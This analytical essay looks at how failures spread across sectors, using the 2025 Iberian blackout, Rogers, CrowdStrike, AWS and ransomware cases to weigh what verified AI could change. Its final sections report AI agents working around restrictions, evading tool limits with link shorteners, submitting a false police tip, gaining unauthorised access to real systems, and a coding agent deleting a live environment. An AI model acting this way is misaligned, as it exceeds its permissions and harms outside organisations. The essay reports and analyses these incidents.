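Official telecoms statistics are more recent and more systematic. European operators must report serious incidents to their national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Register (2013) reported ENISA's results for 2012, when 18 countries recorded 79 major outages. System failures contributed to 76 per cent of them, cyberattacks to 8 per cent and human error to 5 per cent. Outages from natural causes, mainly storms and heavy snow, lasted 36 hours on average, compared with four hours for cyberattacks.

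These categories describe the kind of cause but not the sector where it began. An outage filed under storms may have reached the phone masts through a power cut, and a system failure could begin in the operator's own equipment or in a supplier's. The outage durations are more useful to a water utility. To keep working through an average storm outage, it would have to run its pumps for a day and a half without the data link, and a proof about the pump controller would not shorten the outage.

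For 2022, authorities in 28 European countries reported 155 incidents with a combined loss of about 11.2 billion user-hours. That averages 72 million user-hours per incident, equivalent to three million people being offline for a day. The total indicates how much harm one sector's failures can do, but the average combines a few enormous outages with many smaller ones.

The CISSM database of cyberattacks is much larger, with 16,729 publicly known events from January 2014 to March 2026. *Beyond Resilience* (2026) compared seven sectors in it, including utilities, finance and healthcare. Sectors close to operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, had higher shares of attacks that disrupted services, caused physical effects or tampered with data. In sectors that mainly handle information, attackers concentrated more on exploitation, such as stealing data.

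The tampering matters for verified AI in critical infrastructure because it is a form of bad input, which news databases rarely capture. It is more common in the sectors where a proof would be most useful and most dependent on accurate readings. But the collection covers deliberate attacks that became public, and comparing sectors does not show how often an attack on one stops another.

The one-way pattern around energy and telecoms described above comes from papers published between 2009 and 2011, and research on dependencies between sectors has continued. *Analysis and lessons identified on critical infrastructures and dependencies* (Luiijf and Klaver, 2021) draws lessons about these dependencies from an empirical data set. Arvidsson, in a thesis at Lund University, calls for a national effort to gather infrastructure data, for secure ways to share it, and for a library of accounts of cascading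 effects. *When digital systems fail* (2026), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, covers digital failures that cross sectors and borders.

### Power and telecoms first

If that pattern still holds, power and telecoms matter to every other member of a niche. Suppose that, of the verified water utility's ten neighbours, power and telecoms each pass on a failure in 5 per cent of years and the other eight each do so in 0.1 per cent. The utility's annual risk is then 10.5 per cent. Eliminating failures from those eight would lower it only to 9.8 per cent, whereas cutting the risk from power and telecoms to 1 per cent each would lower it to 2.8 per cent.

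The utility can get that reduction by buying its own generator, water storage and local controls, which work whatever caused the outage. Or the power and telecoms companies can prevent more failures, partly by verifying their AI, which would help all their customers. But verification would do little about storms, which caused the longest telecoms outages in the 2012 figures.

Power is easier than telecoms to place inside a boundary because its substations and control rooms are physical sites with known owners. Telecoms now extends well beyond the phone network. Klaver and Luiijf count internet exchanges, domain names, security certificates and satellite timing among the critical digital services, along with cloud companies outside the traditional sectors. A niche that included the phone network but left out the cloud service running its control software would protect only what people in 2009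 would have recognised as telecoms.

Requiring verified AI for cloud services as well raises the cost. If verified AI costs ten times as much per action as ordinary AI, and power and traditional telecoms account for 1 per cent of all AI actions, using verified AI only in those sectors adds 9 per cent to total AI spending. If cloud services bring the share to 5 per cent, the increase is 45 per cent.

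## Failures that spread through power, telecoms and payments

A database built from news reports can show how often failures spread between sectors, but rarely how they spread. Official investigations show how, because investigators work from the companies' own logs. Readers can also use the investigators' reports to ask what verified AI would have changed for the sector that received the failure. The answer depends on whether the aim is to keep a service running, make it fail safely or restart it afterwards.

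### Half a minute in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official inquiry from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years. It was also the first caused by excessive voltage. The Spanish government committee's report, La Moncloa's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, times the collapse to the millisecond.

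A grid must keep its voltage within a set range. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, while power stations and large coils called shunt reactors can lower it by absorbing reactive power. Demand was low that spring morning, so voltages were already high. A power station in the south that should have helped to control them had become unavailable the evening before, and the grid operator had not replaced it. Shortly after noon, power flows began to swing across the grid. The operator damped the swings with standard measures, such as reconnecting lines and cutting exports to France, but these also raised the voltage. It ordered another power station in the south to start, which would have taken an hour and a half.

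Generators disconnect themselves when the voltage gets too high. At 12:32:57, plants producing 355 megawatts tripped in Granada. They had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants tripped, in larger waves of 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 a second later. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the European inquiry, put the point of no return at 12:33:18. The last generator tripped about 12 seconds later.

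Portugal's experience is a hard test for the idea of confining verified AI to critical infrastructure. Portugal's main network had an upper voltage limit of 420 kilovolts, compared with 435 in Spain, and no Portuguese generators had disconnected before 12:33:18. The country still lost all its power within seconds. Better control inside Portugal could have done little about a failure that spread so quickly from Spain.

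The failure stopped where automatic equipment cut the connections. Protective relays had opened the ordinary lines to Morocco and France by 12:33:21, and the failure had no noticeable effect on the rest of Europe apart from a small area of south-west France. The Balearic Islands lost the 96.5 megawatts they were importing from the mainland when their cable shut down, and their frequency fell from about 50 hertz to 49. Local power stations had enough generation running to make up the difference, so no customer lost supply and the islands could run alone for nearly 26 hours, until the cable came back into service the next afternoon.

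### Defences that met their specification

Spain's last line of defence was automatic load shedding, which is meant for a shortage of generation and cuts off customers in steps as the frequency falls. All six steps were triggered on 28 April, but La Moncloa's committee concluded that they were unsuited to the event. Cutting off customers may have made things worse, because it reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage.

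A proof that the scheme disconnects the right customers at the right frequencies would have remained valid throughout the collapse. The mistake was in the specification, which was written for a different kind of emergency. The rules for generators had a similar gap. Most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage, and the rules did not allow them to do otherwise. The rules for conventional power stations did not specify how quickly they had to respond. A verified controller could have followed those rules without steadying the voltage.

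According to ECO News, the experts told journalists that the technology for voltage control was ready, but that nobody had made it mandatory because high voltage had never caused such an incident. A world model of the Spanish grid written in 2024 might well have left out high voltage as a cause for the same reason.

Verification could still have helped the grid in two ways. Staff switched the shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected, with no time to connect the rest. An automatic controller could have acted faster, and operators would have more reason to trust one proven never to lower the voltage too far. ENTSO-E also found that many generators' protection settings differed from the requirements or from what the grid needed. Software could check such settings against a formal rule before a plant connects.

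But one inverter company reported that small generators of under 1 megawatt, such as household solar panels, had also tripped. A niche that covered power stations and control rooms would leave these out, even though together they can take a lot of power off the grid. The inquiry also could not establish why some of the large plants had tripped. Some owners told the panel they had no fault records, so even the investigators lacked the data for an accurate model of these neighbours.

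### The restart, hour by hour

To restart a grid after a blackout, engineers first energise small sections, called islands, using power from a neighbouring country or from hydroelectric stations that can start without outside power (a black start). They add generators and customers in blocks, keeping supply matched to demand, then join the islands. The times below come from La Moncloa's committee and, for gas, from *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), a review by CNMC, the Spanish energy and telecoms regulator.

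| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grid fails. Refineries and gas import terminals stop, and most petrol stations can neither pump fuel nor take cards |
| 12:44 | Power arrives from France |
| 13:07 | The first customers are back, drawing 31 megawatts |
| 14:34 | The southern island loses its supply from Morocco and has to start again |
| 14:46 | All nuclear power stations have outside power for their own equipment |
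| 15:00 | The first gas import terminals recover |
| 17:49 | The first two large islands join |
| 18:36 | Spain sends power to Portugal for the first time |
| 22:30 | About half of Spanish demand is back |
| 02:00 | The last gas import terminals recover |
| 07:00 | 99.95 per cent of supply is back |

Several stations with a duty to provide a black start slowed the restoration because they could not run steadily by themselves and joined only after power had reached them from elsewhere. The operator had based its restoration plans on information exchanged with the stations' owners. In assume-guarantee terms, the plan was sound but some of the owners' guarantees were false. Testing the stations would have exposed this more directly than a proof about the plan.

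Distribution companies also had communications problems. They could not operate some substations remotely even after power had returned to them, so they had to send crews. Control centres then had trouble talking to the crews and, in a few cases, to the national grid operator. CNMC describes this as an interdependency, in which the lack of electricity disrupted telecoms networks and the telecoms problems complicated the return of electricity. This is a well-documented escalating failure, the kind of loop that news databases tend to miss.

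Verified AI could probably have helped the power sector most during the restart. Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, says that its teams carried out more than 7,000 remote switching operations. Every step has to keep supply and demand balanced within an island, and a setback can undo earlier work. The southern island lost the 90 minutes of work done since power had first arrived from Morocco at 13:04. A controller proven to keep that balance at every step could let engineers move faster. However, it would reach the substations through the same remote-control links that were failing, so its usefulness would depend on the batteries in the telecoms equipment.

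### What ran on its own supplies, and for how long

The blackout also tested backup supplies on a large scale. CNMC describes how Spain's gas, fuel and hospital services coped. For Portugal, *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) compares the mobile operators, and *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, an article from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, describes the operators' equipment.

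| Service | What it ran on | How long it lasted | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balearic grid | Local power stations | Nearly 26 hours | A brief fall in frequency |
| Gas supply in Spain | Gas already in the system, plus imports from Algeria | Met all demand during the 2½ to 13½ hours that the import terminals took to recover | Gas retailers without generators had trouble communicating |
| Spanish hospitals | Diesel generators | Until the grid returned, which took over 18 hours in a few places | A few generators failed or started late, and some had trouble getting fuel |
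| Spanish petrol stations with their own backup | Their own supply | Kept selling through several hours of disruption | Stations without backup closed |
| Portuguese mobile networks | Batteries at the masts and about two dozen mobile generators | Differed widely between operators | One operator with weak backup suffered a widespread collapse |

The last row shows how much preparation matters. All the Portuguese operators lost grid power at the same moment, but Kehoe found that one had far fewer outages because it had invested in backup power. Mobile generators could not have made up for missing batteries, because a national operator may need up to 5,000 masts, about 200 for each of the two dozen generators.

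Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025) reports that the Portuguese telecoms regulator found access to the 112 emergency number was severely restricted on fixed networks, but still worked wherever at least one mobile network was up. For emergency calls, one operator's mobile network could therefore stand in for another's.

Fuel supply was a less obvious weakness. Spain always keeps at least 92 days of fuel in stock, but moving it takes electricity. During the blackout, loading equipment stopped at many storage terminals, trains stood still and roads were congested. CNMC warns that in a longer blackout some of the fuel might not have been delivered, because some sites in the supply chain had no generators and some generators could run only for a limited time. Hospitals' generators therefore depended on a supply chain that also needed generators. Generators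 are also dangerous when untrained people use them. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that at least seven people died as an indirect result of the blackout, three of them from the fumes of emergency generators.

The invented utility shows what these times could mean for a town's water supply, which CNMC's review does not cover. If the utility's tank held 9,200 cubic metres at 12:33 and demand was at its heaviest, the water would reach the fire reserve level at about 20:20 and run out just after midnight. If power returned at 22:30, the town would have had water throughout but used more than half of its fire reserve. A verified controller that closed the valve at 20:20 to protect the reserve would have left the town without water for over two hours.

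Shops could not take cards because communications had failed, and no proof about a bank's AI could have kept the service running. Verification could still help a payment system fail safely, for instance by guaranteeing that an interrupted transfer neither loses money nor sends it twice.

A decree due before the end of 2026 would require Spanish telecoms operators to extend their battery backup so that 75 per cent of the population keeps mobile coverage for four hours, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026). On 28 April, four hours of backup would have ended at 16:33, more than an hour before the first large islands joined. Kaschnitz suggested guaranteeing telecoms for at least 24 hours in widespread outages. That would have lasted until 12:33 on 29 April, when nearly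 all customers had power again, although the committee's timeline puts full restoration at 14:36.

CNMC adds that a target based on population could leave out rural areas, where the government committee found that crews had to restore more substations, farther apart, to meet the same demand. If mobile coverage fails first there, crews would lose contact where they have to drive the most. The draft decree does include the cheaper remedy of restoring electricity to essential telecoms sites first. Similarly, in simulations by Parandehgheibi and colleagues, keeping the communications nodes powered stopped the cascade.

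### How much of the Italian loop is on record

Buldyrev and colleagues made the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 the standard example of failures passing back and forth between power and communications. In their account, power station shutdowns disabled communications nodes, and the loss of those nodes caused more power stations to shut down.

The official investigation describes a different sequence. Just after 3 a.m., a tree fell on a power line in Switzerland. According to Modern Power Systems (2004), the committee's final report named two primary causes, that the line could not be switched back on and that the Swiss operators responded too slowly. UCTE, then the association of European grid operators, says in *After the Italian nation-wide black-out on 28 September 2003* that a second Swiss line tripped about 20 minutes later, followed almost at once by every line between Italy and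 the rest of Europe. Berizzi (2004), in *The Italian 2003 blackout*, explains that the loss of imports made the frequency fall, and that automatic load shedding could not cut enough demand to restore the balance.

These accounts explain the collapse without a communications failure. They trace it from the Swiss grid to the Italian grid, and the causes they list do not include failed communications equipment bringing down power stations that would otherwise have survived. Communications equipment must have lost power once the grid was down, and this may have slowed the restart, as it did in Spain. But a slower restart is outside the theorists' model, which covers only feedback that spreads the collapse. The best-known example therefore gives the mathematics of coupled networks much less support, though the mathematics itself is unaffected.

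Italy is nevertheless a good case for verification inside the receiving sector. When its grid separated from its neighbours, its power stations were producing only 75 per cent of demand, so a load-shedding scheme had to cut at least 25 per cent, and more if generators tripped as the frequency fell. Engineers could state this requirement precisely and try to prove that a controller meets it for any loss of imports and an agreed number of generator failures. At least a quarter of demand would still go unserved, but the rest of the country could keep its power. The same kind of proof would not have helped in Spain, where the problem was voltage.

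The best chance to prevent the blackout came in the 20 minutes after the first line tripped, but the people who could act were in Switzerland. A verified system in Rome could not have switched a Swiss line, and the Italian authorities struggled to find out afterwards what had happened there. The Italian and French energy regulators, AEEG and CRE (2004), complained that the Swiss energy office had given them no information and had wanted the grid companies under investigation to take part in the inquiry.

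### One telecoms operator and a country's card payments

On 8 July 2022, a mistake at Rogers Communications, one of Canada's largest telecoms operators, caused an outage that disrupted the country's payment system. The outage lasted just over 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian telecoms regulator. More than 12 million customers lost service, including organisations that ran electronic payments and Interac e-Transfer, a widely used way of sending money between bank accounts. CBC (2024) reports that people also lost access to the 911 emergency number.

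During a network upgrade, a configuration error flooded the routers at the core of Rogers's network with data, and they crashed. BIV's *CRTC posts independent report on Rogers outage, says company made necessary changes* reports that reviewers found that different settings on those routers could have prevented the failure. Inside Rogers, the failure was bad input, since working equipment received data it could not handle. For the payment system, it was a loss of service that ended only when Rogers repaired its network.

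Interac, which runs the main debit card network, was connected only through Rogers. Verified AI at Interac or at a bank would have been cut off along with everything else. A second telecoms supplier would have kept payments going, provided it did not share Rogers's equipment or make the same mistake. A shop that kept a Rogers phone in case its Rogers broadband failed had no backup, because the same core network carried both mobile and fixed services.

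The loss of 911 is harder to explain, since the other Canadian networks were still running. In Portugal, a single surviving mobile network was enough for emergency calls. Canada probably differed because many Rogers masts still had power and were transmitting, so phones stayed connected to a network that could no longer complete their calls. When a mast loses power, phones look for another network. Switching off a failed network's masts may therefore be the safest option for emergency calls. A verified controller could enforce that rule, but it would belong in Rogers's network, where the emergency services cannot influence the software.

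At Rogers too, verification would have been most useful for preventing the outage. A limit on how much data a core router accepts is a simple rule, much like the pump rule, and engineers could prove that no configuration change removes it. Most of the benefit would have gone to banks, shops and people who needed an ambulance rather than to Rogers, which is the gap between private and shared benefit that Kunreuther and Heal describe.

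Rogers promised to physically separate its mobile and internet networks so that one error would be less likely to disable both, according to Futuriom's *Rogers Comes Clean on July 8 Outage* (2022). It also pledged to invest $10 billion over three years, using AI to help make the network more reliable. Two years later, the regulator concluded that Rogers had dealt with the cause of the outage, according to the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024). A payment company that verifies its own AI may still depend on a telecoms operator that uses unverified AI to run its network.

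### When the customers disconnect

Power grids also depend on their customers, because supply must match demand at every moment. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to disconnect from the grid almost at once, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand. The *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, uses the event to warn operators about similar losses of demand.

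The line suffered six short faults. Power Magazine reports that each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut local voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. The grid's protective equipment cleared all six correctly. The data centres disconnected because of their own protection settings, not because utility equipment cut them off. Most of the lasting loss, about 1,260 megawatts, came at the third dip. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a NERC presentation, calls this "3 strikes you're out". The data centres' controls tolerate a dip or two, but after the third they move the site to backup power and keep it there.

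Each data centre's system worked as intended by protecting its computers. But so many had similar settings, a shared cause, that they disconnected at the same time. Unlike in a usual loss of service, the grid lost a set of its customers. With less demand, its frequency rose slightly and took four minutes to settle. The voltage climbed to 107 per cent of normal, and operators had to disconnect equipment to bring it down. The data centres stayed off the grid for hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* explains that staff at many sites had to reconnect them by hand.

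A similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts occurred in the same area in February 2025. The following month, Bauer still listed as unresolved whether large electricity users should have to register with NERC and whether NERC should write standards for connecting them. At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, another fault on a 230-kilovolt line caused data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts to switch to backup power. In *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) calls it the largest such event that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, and NERC's standards allow 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centres were disconnecting too early and should have stayed on the grid.

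Verifying the controllers at the data centres might have changed nothing. If the specification says that the computers must never lose power, moving to backup at the third dip satisfies it. Verification could make matters worse if hundreds of sites bought the same verified product, because they would all disconnect at the same moment. To help the grid, the specification would have to limit when a site may disconnect and how quickly it returns, because 3,800 megawatts of demand coming back at once would be another shock. Owners have little reason to pay for such limits, so the grid operator or a regulator would probably have to impose them.

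For the grid, a proof would need an assumption about how much demand a single fault can remove. After the losses of July 2024 and February 2025, engineers might reasonably have chosen 2,000 megawatts, a third more than anything they had seen. On 22 July 2026, the loss was nearly 4,000 megawatts.

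## Failures that spread through shared software and AI

The Virginia data centres that disconnected together had similar settings, but they also drew power from the same grid. Software can link organisations that have no physical connection. An airline in Australia and a hospital in Boston can both stop in the same hour if a program they both use fails.

### One bad file

CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells Falcon, a program that detects intruders on its customers' computers. Falcon has to watch everything a computer does, so part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a single fault can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a routine update at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024 to collect data on possible new attack techniques. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later.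 Computers that had already received it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected more than 8.5 million Windows users, according to Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike’s CEO Says 97% of Sensors Hit by Outage Back Online* (2024). That was under 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

The update was a file of patterns that a Falcon component, the Content Interpreter, compared with activity on the computer. The new patterns called for 21 pieces of information, but the rest of the program supplied only 20. When the interpreter looked for the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list and Windows crashed. Another component, the Content Validator, had approved the file because it also expected 21 pieces. SecurityWeek's summary of the company's later analysis lists the causes as this mismatch, the faulty memory read and a missing test.

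A language like Ivory, which was used on the HACMS drone, would have prevented the faulty memory read. The validator's mistake is more worrying for people who rely on proofs. The validator checked the file correctly, but against a false description of the program that would use it, and a proof that assumes something false about its environment goes wrong in the same way.

### Which sectors stopped

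The update created a natural experiment, an event that happens to treat similar organisations differently, as a researcher might have arranged. According to *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the fault affected only Windows 10 and later versions. Mac and Linux computers kept working, even in the same offices and on the same power supply, so the damage depended on which software a computer ran.

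The CrowdStrike outage reached sectors with little else in common. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) lists aviation, emergency services, finance, healthcare and retail, but adds that Microsoft's cloud had a separate outage the day before, so CrowdStrike may not explain every disruption that week. Slides from the Northeast Gas Association, a US industry body, report over 2,000 cancelled flights and 9,200 delayed ones. Emergency dispatchers in three states had to work manually, and TD Bank, PayPal and Venmo had temporary problems. The slides record no impact on telecoms or energy delivery, apart from disrupted customer support.

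I would treat those last entries with some caution. The same slides list only 12 affected hospitals, but researchers at the University of California San Diego, who measured hospital networks from outside, later found disrupted services at 759. The evidence for electricity is better. On the day itself, the grid operators for the Midwest and New York told Public Power Current, a trade news service, that the grid was running normally.

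A commentator on Energy Central, an industry website, says the control rooms kept running because reliability rules for North American grids require utilities to test an update before installing it on important systems. The commentator adds that control centres have backups, which utilities must practise switching to every year.

The testing rule is a plausible explanation, but it can't be the only one. At the time, customers could hold back new versions of Falcon but not its pattern files, so holding back versions protected a utility only if it had also blocked those files. Some control rooms were probably safe because their computers couldn't reach CrowdStrike's servers, and others because they ran different security software. Nobody has published a count of how many control rooms each of these protected. The argument about backups is even weaker, because a backup centre with the same software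 and connection would have received the same file within the same 78 minutes.

Apart from a lucky choice of software, all these explanations depend on someone having decided what could enter the control room and when. This is encouraging for the niche because a utility can make that decision without its suppliers' cooperation. The decision also matters for verified AI. If the pump controller had run on a Windows machine with Falcon installed, it would have crashed even though its proof was still valid. The operator had deliberately placed the security program inside the boundary, where it had more power over the machine than the controller did.

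Recovery was slow because staff had to repair many computers by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take over two million hours. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so recovery was practically complete.

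### A cloud region as a neighbour

A cloud outage spreads differently, because customers depend on a service that the supplier runs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from groups of data centres called regions. Its northern Virginia region broke down late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, and took 14½ hours to recover. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how it happened.

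Many customers and other parts of AWS use DynamoDB, a database service. Computers find it by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS). A program called the Planner regularly drew up new lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put those lists into effect. The copies ran independently at separate sites so that the service could survive the loss of one.

That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, a second Enactor installed a much newer list. The slow Enactor then replaced that list with its own older one. The second Enactor was deleting lists that were many generations out of date, and it deleted the old list that had just come into use. DynamoDB's main address no longer pointed to any servers. The automation could not repair it, so engineers had to fix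 it manually.

No hardware failed, and each Enactor followed its instructions. The failure came from an interaction between copies that were running for safety, the danger Perrow saw in extra safety devices. A proof could have ruled it out, because an old list can never replace a newer one if the check and the replacement happen in a single step. Amazon's engineers have used formal methods since 2011 to check the designs of core services, including how DynamoDB copies its data, but this did not prevent the failure because the fault was in the software that managed DynamoDB's addresses.

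The trouble then moved through other AWS services.

| Service | Why it had trouble | When the trouble ended on 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Its main address was empty | 2:40 a.m. |
| Launching new servers | The software that keeps track of physical machines could not reach DynamoDB | 1:50 p.m. |
| Load balancers, which spread traffic among servers | New servers went into use before their network settings had arrived, so health checks failed | 2:09 p.m. |
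| Amazon Connect, which runs call centres | The load balancers and other services it relies on were failing | 1:20 p.m. |

This chain is longer than most in the outage records. But it stayed within one company, so it would probably have appeared as a single incident in a database built from news reports.

Most of the delay came after the original fault was gone. During the outage, the software that manages physical machines had lost its records of which machines it was responsible for, and it then tried to renew all those records at once. Suppose such a system can complete 100 renewals a minute, and 1,000 machines request one at the same time. If it works on all of them equally, each renewal takes ten minutes. If requests expire after five minutes, none finishes and all start again. AWS calls this congestive collapse and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers ended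 it by limiting new requests and restarting some of the computers, much as Spain's grid operator reconnected customers in blocks.

Servers that were already running kept working normally throughout. A water utility with control software on one of them would have noticed nothing unless it needed to restart the software that night. Its staff might also have been unable to sign in to AWS, even from another region, because some sign-in methods depended on Virginia.

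A small incident in AWS's report illustrates the difference between loss of service and bad input. The customer support system switched to another region as designed. It could also bypass the system that looks up customers' accounts if that system failed to respond. But the lookup system returned invalid responses, so the bypass did not operate, and customers with legitimate accounts could not open support cases.

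The outage affected people far from Virginia. Callers to businesses that use Amazon Connect heard busy tones or dead air. In Britain, Lloyds Bank customers and users of the tax authority's website had trouble. The outage also took OpenAI's ChatGPT offline, according to the Financial Times story *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. An operator using ChatGPT to help diagnose the outage would have lost access to it too.

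AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide while it worked on a fix. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, because the checks had taken healthy machines out of service. Engineers could prove that the software obeys such a limit, as with the routers at Rogers.

### Stopping with sound controls

A critical system can also stop when nothing is wrong with its own controls. Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 criminals entered its office network through an old remote-access account protected only by a password, and encrypted files for ransom. There is no public evidence that they reached the control systems that run the pumps. Joseph Blount, then the company's chief executive, told a Senate committee that it shut the pipeline down to keep the malicious software from spreading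 to the control network. The pipeline was shut for about five days, and drivers rushing to fill their tanks emptied petrol stations across the south-east.

Verified AI in the pump controls would not have kept the fuel moving, because the controls were not the problem. A verified boundary between the office and pump networks might have helped, because proof that nothing in the office could send commands to the pumps would have given Colonial a good reason to keep pumping. Colonial would still have needed the office systems to bill customers for the fuel.

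On 3 June 2024, ransomware disabled most of the computer systems at Synnovis, which runs pathology laboratories for several hospitals in south-east London. The hospitals could no longer get blood test results quickly. They still had electricity, operating theatres and staff, but surgeons need donor blood that matches the patient's, and laboratories were matching it far more slowly. According to NHS England, the two worst-affected hospital trusts had to postpone over 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 planned procedures.

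The hospitals could fall back on type O blood, which most patients can safely receive without a match. But hospitals across the country share that reserve. In late July, NHS Blood and Transplant, which supplies hospitals in England, asked them to restrict their use of type O, citing extra demand after the attack and a shortage of donors keeping appointments. The failure at one laboratory company had affected hospitals that were not its customers by depleting a backup that all of them shared.

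If the critical infrastructure using verified AI had included laboratories, it would have included Synnovis. But a proof that the company's analysers behave safely would not have stopped criminals from locking the computers that deliver the results.

### AI agents on other people's websites

None of the failures described so far began with general-purpose AI. CrowdStrike's file and Amazon's address software were conventional programs, and people planned both ransomware attacks. The best-documented cases of AI causing trouble for outside organisations come from AI companies' own disclosures.

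Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but outsiders cannot easily check this because it withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

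One case did become public. On 18 July, researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the form for tips. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that it wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to have seen someone matching the description. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later.

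The tip was bad input for the police site. The model had left the contact fields empty, which may have helped the filter catch it. Water companies also have forms for reporting leaks and requesting disconnections, and a more complete false report might send a repair crew to the wrong street.

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours persistence. When the model could not complete a task as given, it looked for a way round the restriction instead of stopping. Asking an agent to respect a boundary therefore gives less protection than enforcing it with permissions like those in seL4.

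More serious cases occurred when the companies tested their models' hacking skills. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. Because of a configuration mistake, the models had internet access even though their instructions said they were in a simulation without it.

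Finding these incidents took a long time. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. A fourth, from January 2026, came to light only in August, in transcripts the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others of similar severity. The same evaluation partner had built all four tests, so the incidents had a shared cause.

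In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access and set the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That 21 per cent rate is alarming, but it comes from a model working on a hacking task with its usual safeguards switched off, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often a supplier's ordinary software agent would fail.

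Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after its October review, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The White House also told AI companies to secure their systems, IANS reports. Cutting the connection is the most reliable remedy, but a supplier's agent needs its connection to order parts or update software.

### The coding tool at Amazon

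In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that in mid-December 2025 engineers at AWS, which many infrastructures rely on, had let an AI coding tool, Kiro, change a system used by customers. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. GeekWire says the account came from four people familiar with the matter.

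Reuters confirmed the outage with an Amazon spokesperson. Amazon disputes the explanation, saying that user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", caused the interruption and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The Decoder reports that the region was in mainland China and that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

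That reply confirms that AI tools were involved. The remaining dispute is partly about blame. If the sources are right, the agent chose a drastic action that it could carry out only because someone had given it excessive permissions, so both the choice and the permissions were causes. Amazon responded by tightening its controls on changes, including by requiring a colleague to review access to live systems. The newspaper also reported a second incident, but Amazon told GeekWire that it had happened outside AWS, so it is poor evidence about cloud services.

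Even by the worst account, this was a small failure. Customers could not see part of their bills for a while, and no other service stopped.

### More flaws, more patches

In 2026, AI may affect outages more where it works well than where it fails. AI tools have become good at finding flaws in widely used software. By mid-November, databases had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Finding a flaw is useful only if somebody fixes it, and every fix changes a working system, which can cause an outage.

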